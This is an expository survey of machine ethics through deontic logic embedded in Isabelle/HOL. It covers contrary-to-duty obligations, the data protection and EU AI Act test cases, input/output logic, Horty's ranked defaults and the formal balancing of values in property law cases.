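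Arguments about all moral properties or all of an agent's purposes need more than this. *Many Logics, One Methodology* (Benzmüller, Kirchner and Pasetto, 2026) lists higher-order modal logic among future extensions, so for those arguments faithfulness still depends on proofs by hand. A faithful embedding also reproduces any faults in the object logic. In SDL, for example, an obligation to post the letter still implies an obligation to post it or burn it.

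### The LogiKEy method

Benzmüller and colleagues built a method around these embeddings and called it LogiKEy, for "Logic and Knowledge Engineering Framework and Methodology". It separates four layers:

| Layer | Content | Data protection example |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | HOL | Isabelle/HOL |
| L1 | object logic | SDL or another deontic logic |
| L2 | moral or legal theory | norms on processing, keeping and erasing data |
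| L3 | application | software that decides what to do with one customer's data |

A contradiction in the bottom layer would ruin everything above it. Benzmüller and Kirchner (2026), in *HOL in HOL*, therefore embedded HOL deeply in Isabelle/HOL and used a model with a single individual to prove that the embedded logic is consistent, with Isabelle checking the proof. The embedded logic has no axiom of infinity and contains no arithmetic, so the proof does not conflict with Gödel's result that a consistent theory containing arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. The embeddings used in LogiKEy do not need an axiom of infinity either. The consistency theorem applies to a mathematical description of HOL's core and does not certify the Isabelle program.

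The developer of an object logic first chooses a logic and a semantics for it, writes the embedding, and uses Nitpick to check that it is consistent. The developer then proves that the embedding is faithful, examines which theorems follow, and runs benchmark problems. A failure at any step can send the developer back to the choice of logic, as can absurd results from a moral theory or application built on that logic.

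*First Experiments with a Flexible Infrastructure for Normative Reasoning* (Benzmüller and Parent, 2018) gives an early example. Its Isabelle file contained the data protection norms and the fact that the processing had been unlawful, and it imported standard deontic logic (SDL). Nitpick found no model, and four provers derived "False". The provers also derived that the company ought to erase the data, that it ought not to erase them, and that someone ought to kill the boss, an unrelated sentence included as a check. Benzmüller and Parent then imported a logic of conditional obligation by Carmo and Jones instead, without editing the norms. This time Nitpick found a model, the provers derived the duty to erase, and the tools rejected the other two conclusions. The new import redefined the obligation operator O, so it changed what the norms meant even though their wording stayed the same.

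### Many logics or one foundation

Benzmüller and two colleagues argue that researchers should keep the object logic open to revision in this way, which they call logical pluralism. They oppose logical imperialism, their term for building a large library of formal theories on one unquestioned logic. Users of such a library inherit assumptions they may never notice. For example, many mathematical libraries stipulate that 1/0 = 0, because provers work faster if they don't have to check for zero. One can then prove that every division by zero gives the same number. Benzmüller and his colleagues accept the convenience but want such conventions to be visible and easy to change.

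Similar conventions affect moral reasoning. For example, every HOL expression denotes something, so "the person Anna promised to help" denotes someone even if Anna made no promise. A user who objects to this can embed a free logic, which allows expressions that denote nothing.

The monist alternative is to find a single foundation rich enough that nobody needs to change it. The most developed candidate discussed is Edward Zalta's *Principia Logico-Metaphysica*. In his theory, ordinary objects *exemplify* properties, while abstract objects can also *encode* them. Sherlock Holmes, for example, encodes being a detective, although no such detective ever lived. The system also allows properties to differ even if they necessarily apply to the same things. This is attractive for ethics, where ordinary HOL has trouble distinguishing one reason from another.

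The pluralists reply that the system's richness is also a drawback, because anyone who rejects the distinction between encoding and exemplifying, or wants to remain neutral about it, has to work against the system. They add that a foundation is a theory about which logic is correct, while LogiKEy is a method for studying logics, including Zalta's. When Kirchner embedded Zalta's system in HOL, the work revealed that a known paradox had returned unnoticed, and the system could then be corrected. This is good evidence that it helps to examine a foundation from outside, but a monist can accept it, since someone can check a foundation and still want only one.

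LogiKEy could also seem monist itself, because it defines every logic in classical HOL. Benzmüller and colleagues answer in their teaching chapter that they chose HOL for its expressiveness and its provers, and that another logic could replace it. This answer is fair for the object logics, which can reject classical principles. But all reasoning *about* an object logic, including the proof that its embedding is faithful, remains classical. This hardly matters for deontic logics like SDL, which are already classical.

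Pluralism is also easier to maintain in a laboratory than in a deployed machine. A smart home's ethical reasoner must use a particular logic to decide whether to keep a recording, and pluralism does not determine which one.

### What constrains the choice of logic

Testing seems pointless if developers can replace the logic whenever they dislike a verdict. For example, a company whose software derives an expensive duty could switch to a weaker logic in which that duty can't be derived.

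A logic has to pass many tests at once, and a change made to fix one result affects the others. If a developer had responded to the contradiction in the data protection case by dropping seriality, Nitpick would find a model and the consistency check would succeed. But under SDL's remaining rules, the norms would still imply both that the company ought to keep the data and that it ought to erase them. No world could be acceptable, so everything would be obligatory, including killing the boss, and the check for absurd obligations would fail.

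There are also ways to tell whether the logic or the theory is at fault. The original axioms of Kurt Gödel's argument for the existence of God turned out to be inconsistent when they were checked with a higher-order prover. The contradiction arises even in the basic modal logic, which assumes nothing about R. Adding conditions on R can only add theorems, so it could not have removed the contradiction, and the natural response was to change the axioms. In the data protection case, the evidence suggested that the logic was at fault. Logical consequence depends on form, so any norms with the same structure are contradictory in SDL. A duty to return a car and a duty to apologise for not returning it can have that structure, yet hardly anyone thinks that they contradict each other.

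A developer should also rule out a bad translation before blaming the logic. Benzmüller and colleagues checked four ways of writing a standard puzzle about violated duties in SDL. In each version, the sentences were inconsistent or at least one followed from another, although in English they are consistent and independent. The failure of all four versions is much stronger evidence against SDL than the failure of one would be.

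These constraints still leave room for abuse. Nitpick searches only finite models, so it cannot confirm the consistency of a logic of agency that requires infinitely many worlds or moments. More importantly, the benchmarks depend on judgements about which conclusions are absurd. Everyone agrees that the conclusion about killing the boss is absurd, but an interested party might say the same of an expensive duty. Settling the logic and the benchmarks before anyone sees the disputed verdict would help, but LogiKEy's steps for choosing a logic do not require it.

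Even fair testing may not show which logic is best. Benzmüller, Parent and van der Torre later tested the data protection norms in another logic of conditional obligation, Lennart Åqvist's system E, and also got sensible verdicts. Åqvist defines obligation using a ranking of worlds from better to worse, which the Carmo–Jones logic does not use. Since both logics handle this example sensibly, it gives no reason to prefer either.

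## Conditional obligation and duties that arise from wrongdoing

Some duties apply only because someone has already done wrong. A driver who injures a pedestrian has to stop and help, and a company that processed personal data unlawfully has to erase it. Logicians call these contrary-to-duty obligations. Any machine that applies norms to real conduct will often encounter them, but standard deontic logic (SDL) cannot represent them properly.

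### Chisholm's paradox

In 1963 the philosopher Roderick Chisholm described a man whose neighbours need help:

1. He ought to go and help them.
2. It ought to be that if he goes, he tells the neighbours to expect him.
3. If he stays at home, he ought not to tell them to expect him.
4. In fact, he stays at home.

These sentences seem consistent, and none seems to follow from the others. Let g mean that he goes and t that he tells them. The most literal translation is Og, O(g → t), ¬g → O¬t and ¬g. The first two formulas imply Ot by axiom K, and the last two imply O¬t. Axiom D rules out having both.

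One can try moving the O. But if sentence 2 becomes g → Ot, it follows from sentence 4, since an "if … then" statement with a false antecedent is true. It would be just as true that if he goes, he ought to rob them. If sentence 3 becomes O(¬g → ¬t), it follows from sentence 1, because he goes in every acceptable world. Every combination therefore fails:

| | Sentence 3 as ¬g → O¬t | Sentence 3 as O(¬g → ¬t) |
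|---|---|---|
| Sentence 2 as O(g → t) | contradiction | 3 follows from 1 |
| Sentence 2 as g → Ot | 2 follows from 4 | 2 follows from 4, and 3 from 1 |

The problem arises because SDL divides worlds only into acceptable and unacceptable ones. The man goes in every acceptable world, so those worlds don't show what he should do if he stays at home.

### The data protection example in standard deontic logic

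The data protection norms that Benzmüller and colleagues tested have the same pattern. The General Data Protection Regulation imposes the duties to process data lawfully and to erase it after unlawful processing. An agreement with the customer might impose the duty to keep lawfully processed data. The company processed the data unlawfully.

Let L mean that the company processes the data lawfully and E that it erases them. The contradiction then takes eight lines:

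| Line | Formula | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | OL | first norm |
| 2 | ¬L → OE | second norm |
| 3 | O(L → ¬E) | third norm |
| 4 | ¬L | fact |
| 5 | OE | lines 2 and 4 |
| 6 | OL → O¬E | line 3 and axiom K |
| 7 | O¬E | lines 1 and 6 |
| 8 | ¬(OE ∧ O¬E) | axiom D |

Lines 5 and 7 together contradict line 8. As in the earlier test with the boss, Sledgehammer also proved an absurd duty, this time to kill Mary, who has nothing to do with the data.

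The proof that Sledgehammer returned derives the conclusion about Mary from the conflict between OE and O¬E without using D, so dropping D would not help. "If E, then if not E, someone kills Mary" is a logical truth, so by necessitation it is obligatory. Applying K twice, with OE and then O¬E, yields the obligation to kill Mary. The same argument works for any other proposition, so a single conflict of duties makes everything obligatory, a result called *deontic explosion*.

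### Ranking the worlds

Åqvist's system E replaces the division into acceptable and unacceptable worlds with a betterness relation, v ≥ u, which means that world v is at least as good as world u. It also treats conditional obligation as a single operator. O(B/A), "B ought to be the case, given A", is true when the best A-worlds are all B-worlds. An A-world is a world where A is true, and it counts as best if it is at least as good as every A-world. As a shallow embedding in HOL, the definition is

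O(B/A) means λw. ∀v((A v ∧ ∀u(A u → v ≥ u)) → B v)

An unconditional obligation is the special case O(B/⊤), where ⊤ is a proposition true in every world.

The data protection example needs four worlds. One ranking that fits the norms is:

| World | Processing | Data | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| w1 | lawful | kept | best |
| w2 | lawful | erased | second |
| w3 | unlawful | erased | third |
| w4 | unlawful | kept | worst |

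To evaluate an obligation, one sets aside the worlds where its condition is false and looks at the best of the rest:

| Obligation | Worlds compared | Best | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| O(L/⊤): process lawfully | all four | w1 | true |
| O(E/¬L): erase, given unlawful processing | w3, w4 | w3 | true |
| O(¬E/L): keep, given lawful processing | w1, w2 | w1 | true |
| O(¬E/⊤): keep | all four | w1 | true |
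| O(E/⊤): erase | all four | w1 | false |

All three norms are true, and so is the unconditional obligation to keep the data. This obligation does not conflict with the obligation to erase the data given unlawful processing, because the two concern different sets of worlds. The norms put w1 at the top of the ranking and w3 above w4, but w2 could be anywhere below w1.

When Benzmüller and colleagues replaced SDL with system E and rewrote the norms as conditional obligations, Nitpick found a model of the norms and the facts. The provers ran out of time trying to derive "False", and Nitpick found a countermodel to the obligation to kill Mary. These three queries show that the contradiction is gone. None of them tests whether the company must now erase the data, which is the question a company would ask.

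### From a conditional duty to a duty now

System E does not give the expected answer to that question. Suppose the actual world is w4, where the company processed the data unlawfully and still has them. Then ¬L and O(E/¬L) are true, but O(E/⊤) is false. In general, system E does not allow *factual detachment*, the inference from A and O(B/A) to the conclusion that B is obligatory. It fails here because O(E/⊤) depends on the best worlds overall, and the company's misconduct does not change which worlds those are. In the definition, the variable w does not occur after "λw.", so an obligation in system E is true at every world or at none.

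System E does allow *deontic detachment*, the inference from O(A/⊤) and O(B/A) to O(B/⊤). If the best worlds are all A-worlds, they are also the best A-worlds, so B is true in them. The first and third norms therefore imply an unconditional obligation to keep the data. The contradiction in SDL depends on both factual detachment (line 5) and deontic detachment (line 7). System E avoids the contradiction because it doesn't allow factual detachment.

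A program can work around the gap by putting the facts into the condition and checking whether O(E/¬L) holds. It then has to select which facts to include. Every formula of the form O(A/A) is a theorem of system E, since the best A-worlds are A-worlds. If the program adds the fact that the company is keeping the data, the only world left is w4, and keeping the data becomes obligatory. The condition should therefore contain only what the company can no longer change. System E has an operator □ for what is settled, but □A requires A to be true in every world of the model. Using □ to treat the unlawful processing as settled would remove w1 and w2 and make the obligation to process the data lawfully false.

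### Ideal and actual obligations

In José Carmo and Andrew Jones's logic, what is settled can vary from world to world. *Faithful Semantical Embedding of a Dyadic Deontic Logic in HOL* (Benzmüller, Farjami and Parent, 2018) defines this logic in HOL and proves by hand that the embedding is faithful. For each world w, the set av(w) contains the worlds still open at w, and pv(w) contains those that were open at some point, including the ones that the people involved have since ruled out. The function ob takes a set of worlds, called a context, and returns the propositions that are obligatory in it. The formula O(B/A) is true when B is obligatory in the context of all worlds where A is true.

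Two more operators use these sets. B is an *actual* obligation at w if it is obligatory in av(w) and false in at least one world there. B is an *ideal* obligation if it meets the same conditions with pv(w) in place of av(w). Because B must be false in at least one world in the set, every such obligation could be violated.

All four worlds were open to the company before it processed the data unlawfully, but only w3 and w4 are open to it now. The company has an ideal obligation to have processed the data lawfully, which it has breached, and an actual obligation to erase it. Both obligations can hold because they concern different contexts.

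The function ob has to satisfy five conditions:

1. Nothing impossible is obligatory.
2. Only what happens within a context matters, so if two propositions are true in the same worlds of X, either both are obligatory in X or neither is.
3. Obligatory propositions can be combined if they can all be true together in the context.
4. If B is obligatory in a context X, then "if X, then B" is obligatory in any wider context.
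5. If B is obligatory in a context, it remains obligatory in any narrower context where it can still be true.

Condition 3 covers any set of obligatory propositions, so its HOL version quantifies over sets of propositions. Condition 5 allows the detachment that system E lacks. If O(B/A) is true, A is settled, and B is still open either way, then av(w) is a narrower context than the set of all A-worlds, so B is an actual obligation.

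The mathematician Bjørn Kjos-Hanssen found that condition 5 conflicts with the logic's other conditions. Benzmüller and colleagues mention this limitation in their survey. The data protection norms show how serious such a conflict can be, assuming that all four combinations of lawful or unlawful processing with keeping or erasing the data are possible.

1. By the third norm and condition 4, it ought to be that if the processing is lawful, the company keeps the data.
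2. Now narrow the context to worlds where the company erases the data. The obligation in step 1 can still be met there, but only if the processing is unlawful. By condition 5, given that the company erases the data, the processing ought to be unlawful.
3. The first norm can also still be met there, so given that the company erases the data, the processing ought to be lawful.
4. Condition 4 extends both results to all worlds. It ought to be that the company keeps the data or the processing is unlawful, and it ought to be that the company keeps the data or the processing is lawful. By condition 3, the company ought to keep the data.
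5. Narrow the context to worlds with unlawful processing. The company can still keep the data there, so given unlawful processing, it ought to keep them.

The second norm requires the opposite. Condition 3 does not combine incompatible obligations, so this is not yet a contradiction, but repeating the argument produces an explosion. Among the worlds with unlawful processing, take only those where someone kills Mary exactly when the company erases the data. Within this set, the duty to erase the data requires killing Mary. In the set where someone kills her exactly when the company keeps the data, the duty to keep the data requires killing her too. Conditions 4 and 3 then imply that, given unlawful processing, someone ought to kill Mary.

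Benzmüller and Parent's tests did not reveal this. They used only obligations of the form O(B/⊤), without the ideal or actual operator, and wrote the duty to erase as an ordinary "if … then" statement. Their file also did not require every combination to be possible, so Nitpick could refute the unwanted obligations with small models that omit some combinations. The tests are therefore weaker evidence for the logic than they first appear. Carmo and Jones published a revised version of the logic in 2022.

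### Genuine conflicts of duty

In the data protection example, the conflict comes from the logic, since on any ordinary reading the company should erase the data. Other conflicts are real, such as when a court orders the company to preserve the unlawfully processed data as evidence and nothing determines whether the court order or the duty to erase takes priority. In that case, neither keeping nor erasing the data is at least as good as the other.

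System E explodes in this case too. A best world has to be at least as good as every other, and no world here meets that condition. With no best worlds, "all the best worlds are B-worlds" is true for every B, so everything is obligatory, including killing Mary. If a world instead counted as best when no other world was better, keeping and erasing would both be among the best options, and neither would be obligatory. This would avoid the explosion, but it would also remove the conflict between the two obligations.

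The philosopher David Lewis proposed a truth condition that avoids both results. If A is possible, O(B/A) is true when there is some world where A and B are both true, and B is also true in every A-world at least as good as that one. Consider three worlds:

- In k, the company keeps the data.
- In e, it erases them.
- In m, it erases them and someone kills Mary.

Neither k nor e is at least as good as the other, and both are better than m. The company ought to keep the data, because it does so in k and the only world at least as good as k is k itself. The same reasoning applies to e, so the company also ought to erase the data. But nobody ought to kill Mary, because the only world where someone does is m, and e is better than m and contains no killing.

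Lewis's condition and system E give the same results when there are finitely many worlds in a single order from best to worst, as in the table of four worlds. They differ when some worlds are not comparable, or when every world has a better one.

Lewis's condition blocks the explosion because it does not always let one combine obligations. The company ought to keep the data and ought to erase them, but it does not follow that it ought to do both, which is impossible. Some reasonable inferences also fail. If a citizen ought to do military or civilian service, and ought not to do military service, it seems to follow that he ought to do civilian service. Under Lewis's condition, this does not follow from those two obligations alone, since they might rest on worlds that are not comparable. A machine using the condition could report a dilemma without drawing absurd conclusions, but it would need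 further information to determine what to do.

### Duties in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, regulates AI systems according to their risk. It is a harder test than a case with three norms. In *Logical Modalities within the European AI Act*, Lawniczak and Benzmüller (2025) catalogued the kinds of statement a formal version of the Act would need and tried out some of them in Isabelle. The full experiments are in Lara Lawniczak's master's thesis, *Towards Automated Ethical Reasoning* (2025), which uses the 2021 draft of the Act.

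Simple prohibitions caused no difficulty. Lawniczak encoded part of Article 5, which bans practices such as manipulating people in ways that cause significant harm, along with a hypothetical system that fits the description. Sledgehammer proved that the system was prohibited. When she left out one of the relevant facts, Nitpick correctly found a counterexample.

She then encoded a contrary-to-duty obligation from Article 16. The provider of a high-risk system must make sure the system meets the Act's requirements and, if it does not, inform the national authorities. In SDL, Sledgehammer proved that the system ought to kill everyone. In the Carmo–Jones logic, the provers found no proof of a duty to kill. Sledgehammer proved the duty to inform the authorities, and Nitpick found a counterexample to the duty not to inform them.

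The contradiction in SDL depends on a third norm, that nobody should inform the authorities if the system meets the requirements. Lawniczak inferred this norm, which the Act does not state, and a provider of a compliant system arguably just has no duty to report it. With that weaker norm, SDL is consistent here. Her success with the Carmo–Jones logic is also uncertain. Her file includes condition 5, and Article 16 with the third norm has the same structure as the data protection example, so the same unwanted obligations follow if all the combinations are possible.

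Agency proved much harder because most of the Act's duties belong to a particular party, such as a provider, an importer or a national authority. "It ought to be that someone informs the authorities" does not specify who must inform them. Sometimes one party's failure creates a duty for another. For example, if a notified body, an organisation that assesses AI systems, no longer meets its requirements, the authority that appointed it must investigate.

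Logicians often represent agency with a "stit" operator, short for "sees to it that". Lawniczak embedded a logic that combines this operator with time and obligation. Sledgehammer proved most of its axioms, but Nitpick could not find a model because it builds only finite models, and the logic requires infinitely many worlds. This is because every world has another in its future, a future world's future is also part of the present world's future, and no world is in its own future. When Lawniczak relaxed the last condition, Nitpick found a model with one world, but also counterexamples to several of the logic's principles.

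She next tried adding agents to the Carmo–Jones logic in two ways:

| | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| How it represents agents | one symbol for each kind, such as "the provider" | individuals, with predicates such as "is a provider" |
| What it can express | duties of providers in general | duties of the provider of a particular system |
| Largest model that Nitpick found | two worlds | one world |
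| Article 16 | correct verdicts | proved the duty to inform, but Nitpick ran out of time on the other checks |

The first version cannot represent a company that is both an importer and a provider, although the Act allows this. The second can, but a model with only one world gives little reassurance about a logic of obligation, because nothing in it could have happened differently. In both versions, the only axiom for the stit operator is that whatever an agent sees to is true. That axiom would still hold if "the provider sees to it that p" just meant p, so it does not capture what it is for an agent to bring something about.

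Lawniczak and Benzmüller did not try to encode three other features of the Act: belief, time and vagueness. Under Article 20, a provider must take corrective action if it considers, or has reason to consider, that its system does not comply, whether or not the system actually complies. Time matters when an importer must check a system before putting it on the market, and phrases such as "strictly necessary" are vague. Lawniczak and Benzmüller suggest existing logics for each feature, but many provisions contain several of these features, and a combination of logics may be harder to automate than any one of them.

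The Act also contains exceptions. It bans the police from using real-time facial recognition and similar systems in public places unless this is strictly necessary for certain purposes, such as a targeted search. Lawniczak split the provision into one rule for uses that fall under an exception and another for uses that do not, and the tools gave the right verdict on both. With this method, whoever writes the rules must list every exception in advance. Lawniczak suggests that a logic with defeasible rules would remove this requirement.

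## Rules with exceptions, conflicting reasons and competing values

Exceptions are hardest to list in advance when they come from other duties. Suppose Anna has promised to return Ben's car by noon. On the way she finds a badly injured cyclist, and if she drives him to hospital she will be late. Most people would say she should drive him. But a rule that always puts rescues above promises gives bad results in other cases. If the cyclist has only grazed his knee, and Ben needs the car to take his daughter to an operation, Anna should keep her promise.

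The philosopher W. D. Ross described such conflicts in 1930 using the notion of a *prima facie* duty. *Moral particularism in the light of deontic logic* (Parent, 2011) explains this as an obligation that binds unless a stronger one overrides it. Anna has one prima facie duty to return the car and another to help the cyclist. Her *all-things-considered* duty is what she ought to do given everything relevant. An overriding duty does not cancel her promise, so she should still phone Ben to explain. Ross gave no general ranking of duties and left each case to judgement.

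Some programmers have tried to make their systems learn the missing ranking. *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics* (Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi, 2020) describes three related systems that learn from examples when one action takes precedence over another. W.D. follows Ross's theory, MedEthEx advises on medical dilemmas, and EthEl reminds elderly patients to take their medication. MedEthEx and EthEl give each duty a weight, add up how well each possible action satisfies the weighted duties, and choose the action with the highest total. Fixed weights are appropriate only if each duty has the same importance in every case, which the example of Anna's two cyclists makes doubtful.

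### Input/output logic

In SDL and system E, a norm is a formula that is true or false. This is odd for an instruction such as "Return the car", which can be fair or unfair but hardly true or false. Input/output logic, which David Makinson and Leendert van der Torre introduced in 2000, treats a norm as a pair (a, x) with no truth value, where a is a condition and x is what is obligatory under it. The logic takes facts as input and uses these pairs to derive obligations as output.

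Suppose a care home has three norms:

- (bleeding, call): if a resident is bleeding badly, call an ambulance.
- (unconscious, call): if a resident is unconscious, call an ambulance.
- (call, wait): if someone calls an ambulance, wait with the resident.

The simplest output operation, called simple-minded output, is

out₁(N, A) = Cn(N(Cn(A)))

Here N is the set of norms, A is the set of facts, and Cn(A) is everything that follows logically from A. Applying N to Cn(A) gives the obligations of all the norms whose conditions are in Cn(A). The outer Cn adds whatever follows from those obligations.

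If the input is "bleeding", the output is "call". It does not include "wait", because the third norm applies only if someone actually calls, and so far there is only an obligation to do so. Now suppose a visitor reports that a resident is bleeding or unconscious but cannot tell which. Neither condition follows from the report, so out₁ yields no obligation, although the staff should call an ambulance either way. *A Reduction of Input/Output Logics to SAT* (2025) sets out three stronger operations, which add reasoning by cases, the reuse of outputs as inputs, or both:

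| Operation | What it adds | Output from "bleeding" | Output from "bleeding or unconscious" |
|---|---|---|---|
| out₁ | nothing | call | nothing |
| out₂ | reasoning by cases | call | call |
| out₃ | reuse of outputs | call, wait | nothing |
| out₄ | both | call, wait | call, wait |

The stronger operations are not always better. When Benzmüller and colleagues tested the data protection norms, the sensible verdicts depended on using a version of out₁, which does not reuse outputs as facts. The input was that the processing had been unlawful, and one output was that it ought to be lawful. If reused as a fact, this output would have contradicted the input, and the contradiction would have made everything obligatory.

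None of the four operations turns a fact into an obligation, so the logic never implies that the resident ought to be bleeding. *Throughput* versions do copy the facts into the output. If they also allow reasoning by cases, they reduce to classical logic, and (a, x) just means "if a, then x".

Given Anna's norms (promised, return by noon) and (injured, drive to hospital), every operation outputs both obligations, although she cannot meet both. If the second norm were (injured, do not return by noon), the output would contain a contradiction and therefore every statement. To avoid this, Makinson and van der Torre look for the largest sets of norms whose outputs are consistent. Here there are two such sets, one with the promise and one with the rescue, and the logic provides no way to choose between them.

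### Embedding norms that have no truth value

A shallow embedding turns each formula into a function from worlds to truth values. This does not work for a norm without a truth value. However, it is true or false that a set of norms *yields* a particular obligation from a particular input. Benzmüller and Parent (2018), in *I/O Logic in HOL*, therefore represented the norms as a set of pairs, G, and defined the output operation as a HOL function. Its central clause is

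∃f((a entails f) ∧ G(f, y))

In words, some condition f follows from the input a, and G contains a norm that makes y obligatory under f. The clause quantifies over propositions, which HOL allows.

Their first attempt failed because they treated propositions as plain truth values and defined "a entails f" as a → f. Given two norms structured like (bleeding, call) and (unconscious, call), the input "bleeding or unconscious" produced "call", which out₁ should not allow. This is the extensionality problem again. "Bleeding or unconscious" always has the same truth value as at least one of its parts, so HOL treats the input as identical to the condition of at least one norm.

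The solution was to make propositions functions of worlds, as in the embedding of SDL. Benzmüller and Parent defined "a entails f" as ∀w(a w → f w), and Nitpick then found a countermodel with two worlds. In the care home example, the resident is bleeding but conscious in one world, and unconscious but not bleeding in the other. "Bleeding or unconscious" is true in both worlds, so it is a different proposition from either condition alone.

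The corrected embedding is still approximate because it derives conclusions from at most three outputs at a time. Benzmüller and Parent also encoded the proof rules of out₁, which removes the limit, but the provers and Nitpick then seemed to perform worse. Two of the rules let a proof pass through an intermediate formula, which a prover working backwards from the goal has to guess. Benzmüller and Parent left the proof of faithfulness to later work.

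Input/output logic can also be automated without embedding it directly in HOL. *Streamlining Input/Output Logics with Sequent Calculi* (2023) translates questions about which norms follow from others into modal logics, including SDL, that HOL provers can already handle. *A Reduction of Input/Output Logics to SAT* reduces the logics to checking whether a propositional formula can be true, for which fast specialised solvers exist. A propositional translation does not cover norms that quantify over people or properties, which were the main reason to use HOL.

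### Reasons as ranked defaults

John Horty developed a theory that also weighs the options in a conflict. It builds on default logic, which Raymond Reiter designed for rules with exceptions. Horty interprets a default A → B as "A is a reason for B". His theory combines the facts of a case with a set of defaults and a priority ordering, in which some defaults rank above others.

Parent sets out the definitions. A *scenario* is a set of defaults that someone might act on. Whether a default is binding in a scenario depends on three conditions:

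- **Triggered:** its premise follows from the facts and the conclusions of the defaults in the scenario.
- **Not conflicted:** those facts and conclusions do not imply the opposite of its conclusion.
- **Not defeated:** roughly, no higher-ranked triggered default supports the opposite conclusion.

A scenario is *proper* if it contains exactly the defaults that are binding in it and can be built step by step from the facts. The agent's obligations follow from the facts and the conclusions of a proper scenario.

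In Anna's case, the promise default is "promised → return the car by noon", and the rescue default, which ranks higher, is "injured → drive to hospital". The facts trigger both defaults and include that she cannot do both actions. The scenario containing only the rescue default is proper, while the one containing only the promise default is not, because the rescue default defeats the promise default. Anna therefore ought to drive to the hospital. The promise default is still triggered, much as Ross's prima facie duty remains after a stronger duty overrides it.

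Without a ranking, both scenarios are proper. Horty develops two deontic logics for this situation. In the first, Anna ought to do whatever at least one proper scenario supports, so she faces a dilemma. In the second, she ought to do only what every proper scenario supports, which here is to either return the car or drive to the hospital.

Reasons can also fail without being outweighed. Suppose Ben phones Anna and releases her from the promise. She no longer has to return the car by noon, but no stronger reason supports keeping it. The release *undercuts* the promise, meaning it stops the promise from being a reason. Horty represents this with a default about another default, "released → Out(d)", where d is the promise default and Out(d) removes it from consideration. Anna should apologise to Ben if the rescue outweighs the promise and makes her late, but not if he has released her.

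The ranking need not be fixed either. In *Reasons as Defaults*, Horty allows defaults to support conclusions about which defaults take priority. For example, if the injury is trivial and Ben's daughter needs an operation, that could be a reason to rank the promise above the rescue. In law, such reasons can come from precedent. *Two factor-based models of precedential constraint* compares two accounts of precedent, which differ in the same way as outweighing and undercutting. On the first, an earlier case gives a court reason to rank the considerations for its outcome above those against it; on the second, to exclude the opposing considerations altogether.

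Reasons that add up are harder to represent with a ranking of single defaults, because two reasons might together outweigh a third that outweighs each alone. *The Logic of Reasons* (Nair and Horty, 2014) treats this separately from priorities. The choice of formal system can also change the verdict. Parent's theory, built on input/output logic, agrees with Horty's in simple cases but can differ when more than two norms conflict.

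### Balancing values in property law

Courts have to resolve conflicts like Anna's, and researchers can compare a formal theory with the published judgments. *Modelling Value-oriented Legal Reasoning in LogiKEy* (Benzmüller, Fuenmayor and Lomfeld, 2020) encodes Lomfeld's theory of legal balancing in Isabelle/HOL. Lomfeld, a lawyer and legal philosopher, interprets a legal rule as a preference between values that holds under certain conditions. For example, if there is a pandemic and voluntary measures fail, public health outweighs freedom of movement. The theory does not need numerical weights.

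Lomfeld arranges four basic values on two axes, with freedom opposite security and utility opposite equality. Each covers two more specific principles:

| Basic value | Principles |
|---|---|
| Freedom | will (individual choice), responsibility |
| Security | stability, reliance (social trust) |
| Utility | efficiency, gain |
| Equality | fairness, equity |

The encoding represents each principle as a set of two basic values. Stability and efficiency both combine security with utility, so the encoding cannot distinguish between them, a limitation that Benzmüller and colleagues acknowledge. The other six principles likewise form three pairs, and the two principles in each pair have the same values.

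To compare principles, Benzmüller and colleagues used a logic with a betterness relation between worlds. "B outweighs A" means that every world where A is observed has a better world where B is observed:

∀s(A s → ∃t(B t ∧ t > s))

Benzmüller and colleagues considered eight definitions of preference, four of which satisfied their minimum conditions for combining values. The one they chose also implies that a principle that outweighs each of two others separately must outweigh them together, so two weaker reasons can never jointly defeat a stronger one. They had no strong opinion on whether this is correct, and chose the definition for its technical advantages.

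They tested the theory on disputes about who owns an animal. In *Pierson v. Post* (1805), Post was hunting a fox with hounds on public land when Pierson killed it and carried it off. The court ruled for Pierson because physical possession creates legal certainty. The formal argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The case concerns the capture of a wild animal, so by a general rule, stability on Pierson's side outweighs will on Post's side.
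2. Post's pursuit shows that he intended to possess the fox, which links a ruling for Post to the principle of will.
3. Pierson's capture gave him possession, which links a ruling for Pierson to the principle of stability.
4. The court must rule for one of them, so every better world supports one of these two principles.
5. Since stability outweighs will, the ruling in every better world is for Pierson.

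Sledgehammer proved this conclusion automatically, and Nitpick found a model of the premises. Benzmüller and colleagues then encoded the case for Post, drawing on the dissenting opinion. In this version, a fox no longer roams freely when a professional hunter is vigorously pursuing it, so the general rule does not apply. A new rule ranks efficiency and will together above stability, because killing foxes protects farms. Sledgehammer proved that Post should win.

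The last case, *Conti v. ASPCA*, concerned a parrot called Chester that escaped from the ASPCA, an animal welfare charity. Conti caught it and the charity wanted it back. For domestic animals, the encoded rule gives more weight to the owner's responsibility and reliance on ownership than to the stability that comes from possession. The court ruled for the charity, and the provers again reached the same verdict.

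These results show that the theory can reconstruct a court's reasoning, but they are weak evidence that it can predict a verdict. The rules already contained the value preferences that decided each case, and Benzmüller and colleagues revised their definition of what it means for a ruling to promote a value while testing it on the same cases. The provers produced arguments for both Pierson and Post, so the choice between them depends on whether one accepts that the fox was still roaming freely and on which hunting rule one adopts.

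The encoding also has two technical weaknesses. First, a ruling counts as recommended if it holds in every better world, so where no world is better, every ruling is recommended. Requiring every world to have a better one would prevent this, but only infinite models meet that requirement, and Nitpick cannot build them. Second, the rules are ordinary "if … then" statements without exceptions. Post's side could not accept the general rule and argue for an exception, so it had to deny that the rule applied to the fox. Benzmüller and colleagues suggest using a defeasible conditional instead.

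### Does morality have principles at all?

Possession of the animal was enough for Pierson to win, but not for Conti. The philosopher Jonathan Dancy thinks that moral reasons depend on context in a similar way and concludes that moral thought does not depend on "a suitable supply of moral principles", a view called moral particularism. Some critics object that particularism refutes itself, since "follow no principles" is a principle. Parent replies that particularism is a claim about the nature of moral judgement and does not tell anyone how to act.

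The argument has two premises:

1. A feature that counts in favour of an act in one case may count for nothing, or count against it, in another.
2. If so, no finite set of principles fixes the right verdict in every case.

It follows that moral judgement cannot depend on such a set.

The first premise is known as holism about reasons. In one of Dancy's examples, borrowing a book from someone is normally a reason to return it to them, but not if they stole it from the library. A reason for an act can also become a reason against it in another case. Pleasure usually counts in favour of an activity, but enjoying someone's humiliation makes the act worse.

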